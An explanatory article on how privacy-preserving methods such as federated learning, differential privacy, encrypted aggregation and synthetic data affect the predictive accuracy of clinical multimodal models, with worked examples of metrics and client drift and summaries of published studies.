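# Privacy-preserving training of clinical multimodal models and its cost in predictive accuracy

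## What do these methods do, and what counts as a loss of accuracy?

Privacy-preserving training techniques build a predictive model from patient data while limiting who can see the data and what anyone can later learn about a patient from the model. Hospitals want them because a model usually predicts better when trained on more patients, but patient records are held by separate institutions that often cannot share them. The main families are federated learning, differential privacy, synthetic data and encrypted computation. Some of these make the model less accurate, so it misses more diagnoses or raises more false alarms.

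A multimodal model uses several kinds of data, such as X-rays, text and blood results, but most of the evidence on how much accuracy is lost to privacy-preserving training comes from models that use only one. *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models* (Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 160 studies covering 710 models that hospitals or researchers had trained without exchanging raw data. Only 12 of those models combined health records or text with X-rays.

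### One patient, several kinds of data

In *A Transformer-based representation-learning model with unified processing of multimodal input*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2023) built IRENE, a typical multimodal model, from the records of 51,511 patients at West China Hospital. Its inputs for each patient are a chest X-ray, the complaint and medical history as free text, age, sex, and laboratory results. IRENE splits the image into patches and the text into words, relates the patches to the words, and produces a probability for each of eight lung diseases, including pneumonia and tuberculosis.

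On 3,558 patients admitted after the training period, IRENE reached an average AUROC of 0.924. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model given only the X-ray reached 0.805. IRENE fell to 0.882 without the laboratory results, 0.860 without the complaint, and 0.543 without the X-ray.

Giving a model the radiologist's written report can ruin the experiment, because researchers often get their diagnosis labels by running software over those same reports. Shahid and Iqbal (2026) tested this on 15,000 chest X-ray examinations in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*. A model with the report text alone scored 0.979, and still scored above 0.973 after they masked the names of the diseases and their synonyms. A model with two images and the indication,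 the short note written beforehand on why the doctor ordered the examination, scored 0.780. The 0.780 is the relevant figure for a model meant to work before a radiologist has read the image, since the 0.979 mostly measures how well a model can recover a label from the text it came from. A task that easy could also hide the accuracy lost to almost any privacy method, so tests that combine X-rays with text should use text that is available when the model makes its prediction.

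IRENE's data came from one very large hospital, and few developers have access to one like it. Data is fragmented even within a single institution. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review, describes health data as split across laboratories, imaging platforms, registries, billing systems and electronic records, with different codes and formats. The law, or uncertainty about it, also hinders sharing between institutions. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development* reports that regulatory uncertainty often deters the people responsible for patient records from sharing them beyond clinical care, and cites Germany as an example of a country where requirements vary by sector.

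A shortage of data affects multimodal models more, because a patient is a complete training example only if the X-ray, text and blood results all exist, are linked to the same person and date from about the same time. *Prospective Evaluation of Multimodal Respiratory Failure Prediction* (Lu and Nemati, 2026) combined intensive-care records with chest X-rays and had to exclude every encounter without an X-ray in its matching window.

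### Four families of methods

In **federated learning**, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends the resulting changes to the model's internal numbers, called an "update", to a server. The server combines the updates into a shared model and sends it back for another round. The hospitals do not share X-rays or blood results with each other or with the server's operator.

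Sharing only model updates does not fully protect the training data. NIST's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, a post by the US standards institute and a UK government centre, describes experiments in which researchers reconstructed nearly perfect copies of training images from the updates alone. It also describes attacks on the finished model, which work no matter how well the hospitals protected the training process. The post uses two common terms for the defences. Input privacy protects what goes into the computation, here the updates. Output privacy limits what someone could infer from the result, here the finished model.

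**Encrypted computation** provides input privacy. It covers several techniques, and they differ in whom the hospitals must trust, as NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains:

- In secure aggregation, each hospital splits its update into shares that reveal nothing on their own, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Every hospital adds up the shares it holds and passes the sum to the server, which can recover the total of all updates but no single update.
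- With homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data without decrypting it, the server adds up encrypted updates. Someone else has to hold the key that unlocks the total, and that party must not collude with the server. (The hospitals can also split the key among themselves.)
- A secure enclave is a sealed-off area of a computer chip that processes the data out of sight of the machine's owner. Here the hospitals must trust the chip's manufacturer.

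Encryption can also protect patient data when the model is in use. A hospital could send an encrypted X-ray to a company's model and get an encrypted answer back, so the company never sees the patient's data. Neither use of encryption changes what the finished model has memorised.

**Differential privacy** deals with the memorising. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a computation releases. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ by a single entry, and a randomised procedure $A$, such as training a model. For every possible set of results $S$,

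$$P\big(A(D_1) \in S\big) \le \delta + e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(A(D_2) \in S\big)$$

A smaller privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, means a stronger guarantee. At $\varepsilon = 1$, adding one patient's entry can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from $\delta$, a very small allowance for failure. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the bound is nearly 3,000 times, though this is a worst case. For neural networks, developers usually meet the definition with DP-SGD, which adds random noise during training. The guarantee holds against anyone who obtains the finished model, but it does not hide the records from whoever runs the training.

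**Synthetic data** replaces real patient data before a dataset is released. A hospital trains a generative model on its real patients' data, uses it to produce artificial records or images, and shares those with outsiders to protect the patients' privacy. ICO's *How can PETs help with data protection compliance*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), points out that synthetic data does not provide output privacy by itself, since personal information may survive in the artificial records. The hospital also still has to process real records to make them. In the guidance's example, a hospital cannot use synthetic records to treat its own patients, because it would make the wrong decisions about their care, but it can generate them for researchers who study regional trends in COVID-19.

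These methods solve different problems, so one can rarely replace another. Suppose three hospitals want to train a model like IRENE and publish it. Federated learning keeps the X-rays and records at each hospital, but the server could still try to reconstruct images from the updates. Secure aggregation stops that, but anyone can still download the published model and probe it for traces of the patients. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* describes how to address this last risk by having every hospital add a little noise to its update before aggregation. The combined model then has enough noise to satisfy differential privacy, even if the server is malicious. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024), a UK government guide, calls this combination privacy-preserving federated learning. It adds that synthetic data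 can support the approach by letting developers test a model's design on artificial records, then train it on real ones before they deploy it.

These methods can affect accuracy in different ways. In ICO's classification, differential privacy and synthetic data weaken the link between a person and the data, which can make the information less useful, while encryption, enclaves and federated learning aim to preserve its usefulness. Whether they succeed has to be tested experimentally. OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* reports that combining methods can make up for the limits of single ones, but that balancing utility, efficiency and usability remains difficult.

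### The measures, and why AUROC is not enough

Whether a privacy method appears to reduce performance can depend on the measure used. In the review by Diniz and colleagues, pooled training (all sites' data in one place) beat decentralized training in 78% of the comparisons that used accuracy, but only 51% of those that used AUROC.

For example, suppose a hospital has 100 patients with suspected pneumonia, 25 of whom turn out to have it. Two models sort the patients into the same two groups of 50 but assign the groups different risks.

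| Group | Patients with pneumonia | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 lower-risk patients | 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 50 higher-risk patients | 20 | 40% | 80% |

*AUROC.* There are 25 × 75 = 1,875 ways to pair a patient who has pneumonia with one who doesn't. In 900 pairs the sick patient has the higher risk. In another 825 the two are tied, which counts as half. That makes 1,312.5 out of 1,875, or 0.70, for both models, because AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve".)

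*Calibration* is the agreement between the stated risks and how often outcomes occur. Model A is perfectly calibrated here because 10% of the first group and 40% of the second have pneumonia, as it predicted. Model B doubles every risk, so it predicts 50 cases when there are 25. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a real model for ovarian tumours with an AUROC of 0.91. If all its risks were divided by 100, the AUROC would be unchanged, but no patient, however likely her cancer, would reach the level at which surgeons choose the more advanced operation.

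*Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy* all require a threshold, the predicted risk at which the hospital acts. If the hospital treats everyone at 15% or above, Model A flags the second group. It flags 20 of the 25 patients with pneumonia, a sensitivity of 0.80, and does not flag 45 of the 75 without it, a specificity of 0.60. Model B flags all 100 patients, so its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.

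Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, which is 0.65 for model A and 0.25 for model B. A useless model that never flags anyone would score 0.75, higher than either. This is why *Machine learning for predicting emergency department visits*, a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, calls accuracy potentially misleading on unbalanced data.

The threshold is a medical choice. For the ovarian model, Van Calster and colleagues discuss a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

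The same thing happens with real patients. Lu and Nemati used records and X-rays to predict which intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours, and tried two pretrained image models in the same framework. The AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.860 and 0.858. They had set the thresholds on earlier data to catch about 60% of cases, but on new patients one version had a sensitivity of 0.391 and a specificity of 0.831, and the other 0.304 and 0.910. These figures are uncertain because the baseline table lists only 14 ventilated encounters out of 247. Still, a hospital that looked only at AUROC would have seen almost no difference between the two versions and no sign that both missed most cases.

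Model B's error is easy to correct by halving every risk it predicts. But knowing that halving is the right correction requires outcome data from real patients at the hospital where the model will run.

Two more measures apply to specific tasks. The Dice score is for segmentation, where a model outlines something in an image, such as a tumour. It is twice the area shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 160/200 = 0.80. The concordance index is for predictions of when an event, such as death or relapse, will happen. Among pairs of patients where it is known who died or relapsed first, it is the share in which that patient had the higher predicted risk. *Beyond AUC*, a clinician's guide to prediction models in oncology, describes it as an extension of AUROC to survival outcomes.

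### Loss compared with what?

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model trained on one hospital's patients has an AUROC of 0.80, a model trained by a federation of hospitals has 0.85, and a model trained on pooled data has 0.86, all measured on the same test patients. Federation then lowers AUROC by 0.01 compared with pooling and raises it by 0.05 compared with training alone. A paper could accurately report either difference in its abstract.

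Pooled training is the right comparator for measuring how much the method itself reduces accuracy, with the patients held constant. It is also the right comparator when hospitals could lawfully pool their data and want to know how much accuracy they would lose by not doing so. Diniz and colleagues recommend pooling when the privacy constraints are manageable and a small gain in performance is clinically critical, or when the disease is so rare that the model needs every available case.

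Whether hospitals can pool their data depends partly on the law, which can change. The European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* describes a common EU framework that allows the reuse of certain health data for research. According to SPMS (2025), a Portuguese health ministry body, researchers will be able from 2029 to apply for data at national or cross-border level and, with approval, process it inside a secure environment. The pooled model behind the 0.86 figure is a realistic option for a project that can get such approval, but hospitals that cannot legally or practically combine their data can only treat the figure as a simulation result, since they cannot deploy the model.

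Those hospitals should use local training as their baseline instead, because they will train alone if they don't federate. But the reported local figure is usually an average across hospitals. A local figure of 0.80 could come from a large hospital at 0.84 and a small one at 0.76. If the federated model scores 0.85, joining would gain the large hospital 0.01 and the small one 0.09. The large hospital might reasonably decide that joining isn't worth the trouble.

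Differential privacy needs a third comparison, with the same training without the noise. Suppose the federated model drops from 0.85 to 0.82 when the hospitals add noise, a loss of 0.03. The noisy model is 0.04 below pooled training, but reporting only that figure would attribute to the noise a loss of 0.01 that came from federation. The noisy model is still 0.02 above local training. If the hospital would keep its local model in-house, the local model in that comparison should have no noise, since it would have no outside users to guard against. If the hospital means to publish its model, the local version needs the same protection as the federated one. Similarly, a model trained on synthetic patients should be compared with one trained on the real patient data used to generate them, and an encrypted calculation with the same calculation on unencrypted data.

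A difference of 0.01 in AUROC is also hard to detect. Shahid and Iqbal tested on 1,349 examinations from 1,136 patients, and the 95% confidence interval around their AUROC of 0.780 ran from 0.749 to 0.811, a width about six times the hypothetical loss from federation. When they compared two models on the same resampled patients, the interval for the difference was much narrower, from −0.004 to 0.010. That interval excludes a large difference, but it includes both 0 and 0.01, so the comparison still can't distinguish a difference of 0.01 from none.

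## How much accuracy does federated training lose against pooled data?

A meta-analysis of models that predict death and a large study of people with HIV both found that federated training lost about 0.01 of AUROC or less compared with training on pooled data. A study of dental X-rays found a loss of 0.074. The loss depends on how the hospitals' data differ and on how long each hospital trains alone before the server combines the results.

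### How federated averaging works

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for training on phones, and it works the same way for hospitals. At the start of a round, every hospital has the same parameters, $w_t$ (the model's internal numbers). Hospital $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ patients, usually for one or more full passes through the data, and ends up with its own version, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages the versions, giving each hospital a weight equal to its share of the $n$ patients in the federation:

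$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

If a hospital with 3,000 patients ends a round with 0.2 for some parameter, and a hospital with 1,000 patients ends with 0.6, the new value is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.30.

FedAvg starts every hospital from the same model in every round because averaging networks that started from different parameters can produce a poor model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same parameters, it had a lower error on the full dataset than either network alone.

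Federated training loses no accuracy in one special case, when each hospital takes a single training step using all its patients and the server then averages the results. Each step adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces its error on the training data, and the slope that gives this direction is called the gradient. The gradient on pooled data is the weighted average of the hospitals' gradients, so the averaged step is exactly the one that pooled training would have taken.

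Training a neural network can take tens of thousands of steps, each of which would otherwise require an exchange with the server. With FedAvg, the hospitals take many steps between exchanges. McMahan and colleagues used it to cut the number of exchanges by a factor of 10 to 100.

### What goes wrong when hospitals differ

The extra local steps reduce accuracy when data differ systematically between hospitals, because each hospital's training then moves the model's weights toward different values. Researchers call such data non-IID.

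Take a model with one parameter, $w$, and two hospitals with equally many patients. Their training errors are

$$F_A(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 \qquad F_B(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 9\,(w-1)^2$$

The best value of $w$ is 0 for hospital A and 1 for hospital B, but B's error rises nine times as steeply as A's when $w$ moves away from each hospital's best value. Pooled training minimises the average of the two errors. The slope of that average is ½[w + 9(w − 1)], which is zero at w = 0.9.

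Suppose each hospital trains to its own optimum before the server averages. The hospitals send back 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. The average error there is 0.625, compared with 0.225 at 0.9. More rounds don't help, because the hospitals return to 0 and 1 from any starting point. The server weights the two values by each hospital's number of patients, which doesn't account for B's patients being much more sensitive to $w$.

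With one gradient step per round, this doesn't happen. If the step size is 0.1, each round halves the distance to 0.9, so a model that starts at 0 comes within 0.01 of the pooled optimum after seven rounds. Anything between these extremes ends up somewhere between 0.9 and 0.5:

| Local steps per round (size 0.1) | Value on which FedAvg settles | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.234 |
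| 5 | 0.71 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.442 |
| Until each hospital reaches its own optimum | 0.50 | 0.625 |

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this effect client drift. They demonstrated it by dividing images of handwritten characters among 100 simulated sites. When they sorted the images so that each site held only a few kinds of character, a simple model needed 258 rounds to reach 50% accuracy with one local pass per round and 711 with ten. With twenty passes, it was still below 50% after 1,000 rounds. When they shuffled the images randomly, the same three settings took 83, 6 and 4 rounds. So more local training per round reduces the number of rounds needed if the sites are alike, but increases it if they aren't.

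### FedProx, SCAFFOLD and fine-tuning

The simplest way to reduce drift is to average the hospitals' models more often. This may be more practical for a few hospitals than for the phones McMahan and colleagues considered, which are often offline or on slow connections. Other methods change the training within each hospital.

**FedProx** keeps the hospitals on a leash. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*. Each hospital minimises its own error plus a penalty for moving away from the model that the server sent:

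$$F_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$$

In the two-hospital example, a penalty of $\mu = 1$ moves the final value from 0.5 to 0.64, and $\mu = 9$ moves it to 0.83. The stronger penalty also slows training, with each round removing 30% of the remaining distance to the final value instead of 70%.

Li and colleagues reported that FedProx raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on average in highly heterogeneous settings. Hospitals would probably gain much less. FedProx keeps the partial work of devices that run out of time, which FedAvg discards, and this matters more for phones than for hospital servers. Karimireddy and colleagues found FedProx slower than FedAvg at every setting they tried in their experiment on handwritten characters, though they fixed FedProx's $\mu$ at 1 and note that tuning it could help.

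**SCAFFOLD**, the method that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed themselves, corrects the direction of each local step. Every hospital keeps an estimate $c_k$ of its own gradient, and the server keeps the average of these estimates, $c$. A local step of size $\eta$ is then

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\big(g_k(w) - c_k + c\big)$$

where $g_k$ is the hospital's current gradient. In the example, the gradients at the pooled optimum of 0.9 are +0.9 for hospital A and −0.9 for hospital B, and their average is 0. After the correction, A's gradient is w − 0.9 and B's is 9(w − 0.9). Both are zero at 0.9, so the hospitals can train for as long as they like and still agree. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), a mathematical analysis of the method, calls this the ideal correction. Real hospitals don't know their gradients at the optimum in advance, so SCAFFOLD estimates them from earlier steps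 and updates the estimates every round.

SCAFFOLD requires each hospital to store its estimate between rounds and send a second list of numbers as long as the model. On the sorted characters, SCAFFOLD needed 77 to 286 rounds, depending on the amount of local training, while FedAvg needed 258 to more than 1,000. The gain in final accuracy was much smaller. After 1,000 rounds, a small neural network reached an accuracy of 0.801 with SCAFFOLD and 0.787 with FedAvg.

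**Local fine-tuning** gives each hospital its own model, because the best model differs between hospitals. Once federated training has finished, each hospital trains the shared model a little further on its own patients. Hospital A's model would move from the shared value towards 0, and B's towards 1. A hospital with few patients may start fitting their peculiarities. There is also no longer a single model to validate.

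### Results across clinical studies

The review by Diniz and colleagues contains 8,149 comparisons. Of its 710 models, 557 were federated and most of the rest were fully decentralized, meaning hospitals exchange updates directly without a server. The percentages below show how often one approach scored higher than the other.

| Measure | Pooled beat decentralized | Decentralized beat local |
|---|---|---|
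| Accuracy | 78% | 83% |
| Dice score | 78% | 72% |
| Specificity | 54% | 76% |
| AUROC | 51% | 82% |

To see how large the wins were, Diniz and colleagues also checked which models reached 0.80 on a given measure. When both models did and the pooled one was ahead, its median lead was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the measure. But in up to 18% of comparisons, only the pooled model reached 0.80. For sensitivity, the median gap in those cases was 16 points. A hospital that joins a federation can therefore expect a small loss in accuracy, though a large one is possible.

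Models trained on one site's data alone usually performed worse than decentralized models. In 12% to 15% of comparisons, the decentralized model reached a score of 0.80 and the local model did not, with median improvements ranging from 7.6 points for AUROC to 27 points for sensitivity.

The 0.80 threshold is crude because it is the same for every disease and every measure. A screening test with a sensitivity of 0.80 misses one in five patients who have the disease. The comparisons also aren't independent, since 1,309 of them come from a single study of decentralized training without a server. When Diniz and colleagues repeated the analysis without the studies that contributed the most comparisons, the percentages generally changed by less than ten points. They did not assess publication bias, and their search ended in March 2024. Counting wins also doesn't measure how good the pooled models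 were.

### Why ranking might survive when accuracy falls

Diniz and colleagues attribute the contrast between accuracy and AUROC to calibration. They inferred this from the pattern of results and did not compare the models' calibration directly.

Federated averaging could plausibly make predicted risks less accurate when disease rates differ between hospitals. Suppose 10% of patients at one hospital have pneumonia and 40% at another. After long local training, each hospital's version of the model predicts risks that suit its own patients, but averaging the parameters may not produce correct risks for either group. If the averaged model overstates everyone's risk by a similar amount, its AUROC stays the same but its accuracy falls, as with model B in the earlier pneumonia example.

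The difference between the accuracy and AUROC comparisons could also reflect the kinds of task for which researchers report each measure, since the two sets of comparisons may not come from the same models. Calibration may not explain the Dice scores, which Diniz and colleagues attribute to difficulties with averaging spatial features.

Reporting calibration for federated and pooled models side by side would settle whether poor calibration causes some of the loss. If it does, that part would be as easy to correct as model B's error. Diniz and colleagues recommend research on combining shared training with local calibration.

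*Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality* (Tahir, Jung and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies with about 1.4 million participants. The average AUROC was 0.81 for federated models (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.85) and 0.82 for pooled ones (0.77 to 0.86). None of the nine studies reported calibration, and researchers have mostly not measured how federated training affects it.

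Those intervals are much wider than the difference of 0.01, largely because the studies covered very different patients, from intensive care to emergency departments. Tahir and colleagues averaged the federated and pooled results separately, so the intervals don't show how precisely the meta-analysis measured the difference. They rated four of the nine studies at high risk of bias, often because of how the researchers handled or reported missing data. All nine studies tested their models only on data from the same sources as the training data.

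One of the nine studies also measured time. Federated training took about 9 times as long as pooled training, and prediction took about 40 times as long. Tahir and colleagues consider the prediction delay negligible in practice, because a hospital would usually make predictions for one patient at a time.

### A clear loss on dental X-rays

Before removing a wisdom tooth, a dentist needs to know whether its root overlaps the canal that carries a nerve through the lower jaw. In *Deep Learning-based Assessment of the Relation Between the Third Molar and Mandibular Canal*, Rubak, Haghighat and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect this overlap, using 5,416 cropped X-rays from public datasets. Eight dentists each labelled a separate set of roughly 600 to 800 images, and each set served as one site in the experiment.

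On the same held-out images, the pooled model had an AUROC of 0.831, the federated model 0.757, and the eight local models an average of 0.672. Accuracy was 0.782 with pooling and 0.703 with federation. Rubak and colleagues had expected federation to be non-inferior to pooling, but it was not, and the difference in AUROC was statistically significant. Federation closed about half of the AUROC gap between local and pooled training.

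The sites' labels differed a lot. One dentist marked an overlap in 12% of images, while the other seven did so in 34% to 41%. The cause is unclear. Three of those seven had labelled images from the same public dataset as the first dentist, which suggests that the first dentist used a stricter standard, but this dentist agreed well with the others on 50 images that all eight had labelled.

The training schedule may matter as much. Rubak and colleagues trained every model for ten passes through the data, split into five rounds of two in the federated case. This equalised computation, but the server averaged the models only five times. They used plain FedAvg and suggest trying methods such as FedProx. The loss of 0.074 is therefore specific to this setup, and more rounds might have reduced it.

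The study also includes a small example in which accuracy fell but ranking did not. On the validation images of the dentist who marked few overlaps, the federated model had a slightly higher AUROC than the pooled model (0.841 against 0.827) but lower accuracy (0.585 against 0.800), with the same listed threshold for both. Only nine of these 65 images had overlaps, so this is weak evidence, but a shift in the predicted risks would produce this pattern.

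The local models differed even more in this respect. On the shared test images, Rubak and colleagues used a threshold of 0.10 for one dentist's model and 0.96 for another's, so a predicted probability of 0.50 would have counted as an overlap for the first model but not the second.

### A small loss across six HIV clinics

*Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller losses. The study used the records of 22,234 people starting HIV treatment at six sites in Brazil, Chile, Haiti, Honduras and Mexico. Its neural networks predicted death, tuberculosis and AIDS-related cancers from information such as age, viral load and immune cell counts. The table gives AUROC, averaged over 250 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

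| Training | Death within 1 year | Death within 3 years | Cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.747 | 0.736 | 0.831 | 0.765 |
| FedAvg | 0.757 | 0.736 | 0.846 | 0.774 |
| FedProx | 0.754 | 0.737 | 0.846 | 0.776 |
| FedProx, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.844 | 0.784 |
| Pooled | 0.762 | 0.743 | 0.848 | 0.779 |
| Pooled, fine-tuned | 0.759 | 0.747 | 0.844 | 0.777 |

FedAvg scored 0.002 to 0.007 lower than pooled training. FedProx made almost no difference. Fine-tuning improved predictions of death and tuberculosis enough that the federated model outperformed the pooled ones, but it slightly worsened cancer predictions.

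These models had several advantages over those in the dental study. Jackson and colleagues searched for good training settings and kept averaging until the model stopped improving. The inputs were a short list of standard clinical variables, which can vary less between sites than X-rays can.

The gap between local and pooled training was also small, at most 0.017, so there was little accuracy for federation to lose. For death within three years, FedAvg was no better than local training. The size of the sites helps explain this. Haiti had 13,456 of the patients, about 60%, and gained almost nothing from federation on any task, while smaller sites gained more. Haiti already had enough data for a good model, and its epidemic differs from that of the other countries.

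Size didn't fully explain the gains, though. The two Honduran sites had 382 and 283 patients, yet the first gained much more than the second in predicting death within a year. Jackson and colleagues randomly reassigned all patients to six artificial sites of the same sizes as the real ones, which removed every difference except size. Smaller sites still tended to gain more, but the gains didn't match those of the real sites. The researchers conclude that differences between populations matter too. That is probably right, but the Honduran figures are weak evidence for it, even with the split repeated 250 times, because only 11 and 13 patients at those sites died within the year.

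In a second simulation, Jackson and colleagues divided only the Brazilian patients into artificial sites and made the sites progressively less alike. As the differences grew, FedAvg and FedProx got worse on all four tasks. In the example they plotted, pooled training remained the best throughout, while local training overtook FedAvg when the sites were very different. Pooled training used the same mixture of patients, so the mixture alone can't explain why the federated models got worse.

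### Which differences between hospitals matter?

Garst, Dekker and Reinders (2025) varied the differences between sites more systematically in *A comprehensive experimental comparison between federated and centralized learning*. They trained several kinds of model on gene measurements, molecules, heart scans, and images of digits and clothes.

*Unequal numbers of patients* caused no visible loss in final accuracy. FedAvg's weights are designed for this.

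Most federated models lost little accuracy when the proportions of each class differed between sites, such as when one site had mostly sick patients and another mostly healthy ones. On a dataset with ten classes of clothing, most did about as well when each site had examples of only about half the classes as when the classes were evenly spread.

The exception was boosted decision trees, a model built from many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. A server can't easily average trees, so the sites took turns adding one. This method failed when a site had to build on trees from a site whose data contained different classes. Hospitals often use boosted trees for tabular records, and results for neural networks may not carry over to these models.

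Unequal classes did little harm in Garst and colleagues' tests because each site made only one pass through its data per round, and most models took the data as a single batch. This is close to the special case in which federated and pooled training are identical, so there was little opportunity for drift. It also explains why SCAFFOLD did no better than FedAvg. The results needn't contradict the experiment with handwritten characters, where sorting the images by class made FedAvg much slower, and they don't show that unequal classes would be harmless with ten passes per round.

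*Different measuring equipment* did cause a federated model to fail. Garst and colleagues used gene measurements from about 11,500 patients to detect acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They treated each of their three data sources as a site. Two had used microarrays, an older technology, and the third had used RNA sequencing. The neural network improved slowly when trained on pooled data and failed when federated, but logistic regression, a simpler model, still worked.

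After each site rescaled every gene to the same average and spread across its own patients, the federated and pooled networks performed alike again. Drift isn't an obvious explanation for the original failure, because the sites averaged their models after every pass. The experiment doesn't identify the exact cause.

If one hospital's patients have higher values because they are sicker, rescaling removes that difference along with the effect of the equipment. Rescaling worked for leukaemia, but a federation would have to check that it works for each task.

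Differences in equipment between hospitals don't always make federated training less accurate than pooled training. Garst and colleagues also trained a larger network on heart scans from four hospitals that used different scanners, and the federated and pooled versions reached similar accuracy. They had first reduced all the scans to the same dimensions and made the split between training and test patients more similar across hospitals.

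Differences in equipment can also make pooled models less accurate, but someone who has all the data can plot it and see that one hospital's values look odd. In a federation nobody sees all the data, so the hospitals have to look for such differences deliberately, for example by comparing each variable's average and spread before training.

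## What changes when the model combines several kinds of data?

*Med-MMFL* (Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) compared federated with pooled training on five multimodal medical tasks. The best federated model scored slightly higher than the pooled model on one task and 7.6 points out of 100 lower on another. Every site in that benchmark had every kind of data, and the loss can be much larger when some hospitals lack one kind. In an experiment with chest X-rays and reports, one federation would have performed better if it had discarded all the reports.

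Most studies don't test what happens when sites hold different kinds of data or when some data are missing. *Conditional Imputation for Within-Modality Missingness in Multi-Modal Federated Learning* (2026) notes that many federated methods assume similar kinds of data at every site. In *FedCoRe*, Roth et al. (2026) call evaluation on complete data "often overly optimistic".

### Where the model combines the data

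**Early fusion** feeds all the inputs into one network from the start. IRENE, which relates patches of the X-ray to words in the medical history, comes close to this. **Intermediate fusion** gives each kind of data its own encoder, a network that turns an X-ray or a note into a list of numbers called an embedding. Further layers combine the embeddings. **Late fusion** trains a separate model for each kind of data and combines only their predictions, for example by averaging the predicted risks.

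Late fusion suits a federation in which some hospitals lack some kinds of data, because a hospital without X-rays can still help train the text model. The other two approaches require that hospital to fill in the missing input with something. But late fusion can only add up the separate evidence from each kind of data. A hazy patch on an X-ray may suggest pneumonia in one patient and fluid from heart failure in another, depending on the blood results, and a late-fusion model can't use those results to change how it scores the patch.

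Intermediate fusion also introduces a new way for federated averaging to fail. Averaging models that make the same correct predictions can produce a model that makes wrong ones, because each fusion layer only suits its own encoder. Suppose an encoder multiplies an X-ray measurement $x$ by $a$, and the fusion layer multiplies the result by $b$. Hospital A finishes a round with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, and hospital B with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 2$. Both models correctly predict $x$, but the averaged model has $a = b = 1.25$ and predicts about $1.56x$.

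This can happen in any network with more than one layer, and starting each round from a shared model limits it. But a multimodal model has several encoders, and each can drift separately. Chhetri and colleagues therefore adapted an existing method, MOON, to penalise each encoder when its embeddings move away from the shared model's. Their version, m-MOON, was the best of six algorithms by 0.3 points on the one dataset they split by real hospital, but it came first in only one of the other 24 settings.

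### When some hospitals have no reports

In *Incongruent Multimodal Federated Learning for Medical Vision and Language-based Multi-label Disease Detection*, Saha, Mishra and colleagues (2025) simulated four hospitals that all had chest X-rays but didn't all have the radiologists' reports. They trained a model to detect 14 findings, using padding in place of the text at hospitals without reports. They also varied how unevenly the findings were spread across the hospitals. The table gives AUROC on MIMIC-CXR, a large public dataset from Boston.

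| Hospitals with reports | Even spread | Uneven | Very uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0.980 | 0.969 | 0.961 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.964 | 0.879 | 0.768 |
| 1 of 4 | 0.945 | 0.800 | 0.701 |
| None | 0.941 | 0.923 | 0.911 |

With an even spread across hospitals, having some reports was slightly better than having none. With a very uneven spread, four hospitals reached 0.911 from X-rays alone but only 0.768 when three of them also used reports. The uneven spread and the missing reports each did little damage alone, but together they greatly reduced accuracy.

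The reports may be part of the problem. Software extracted the MIMIC-CXR labels from these reports, so the text can reveal the labels. Hospitals with reports may then train the shared network to rely on the text and make little use of the image, while the others train it to rely on the image. Saha and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, text that reveals less about the labels, such as the doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, might do less harm.

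The same pattern appeared on Open-I, a much smaller dataset, but the figures there look noisy. The image-only federation scored higher when the findings were very unevenly spread (0.752) than when they were even (0.669), the opposite of the expected effect.

FedProx, which keeps each hospital's model close to the shared one, barely helped. In the very uneven case with three sets of reports, it raised AUROC from 0.768 to 0.770. The most effective fix was a report generator trained by one hospital that had both X-rays and reports. Hospitals without reports used it to generate them from their X-rays. AUROC rose to 0.934 with three hospitals holding real reports and to 0.921 with one, both better than with X-rays alone.

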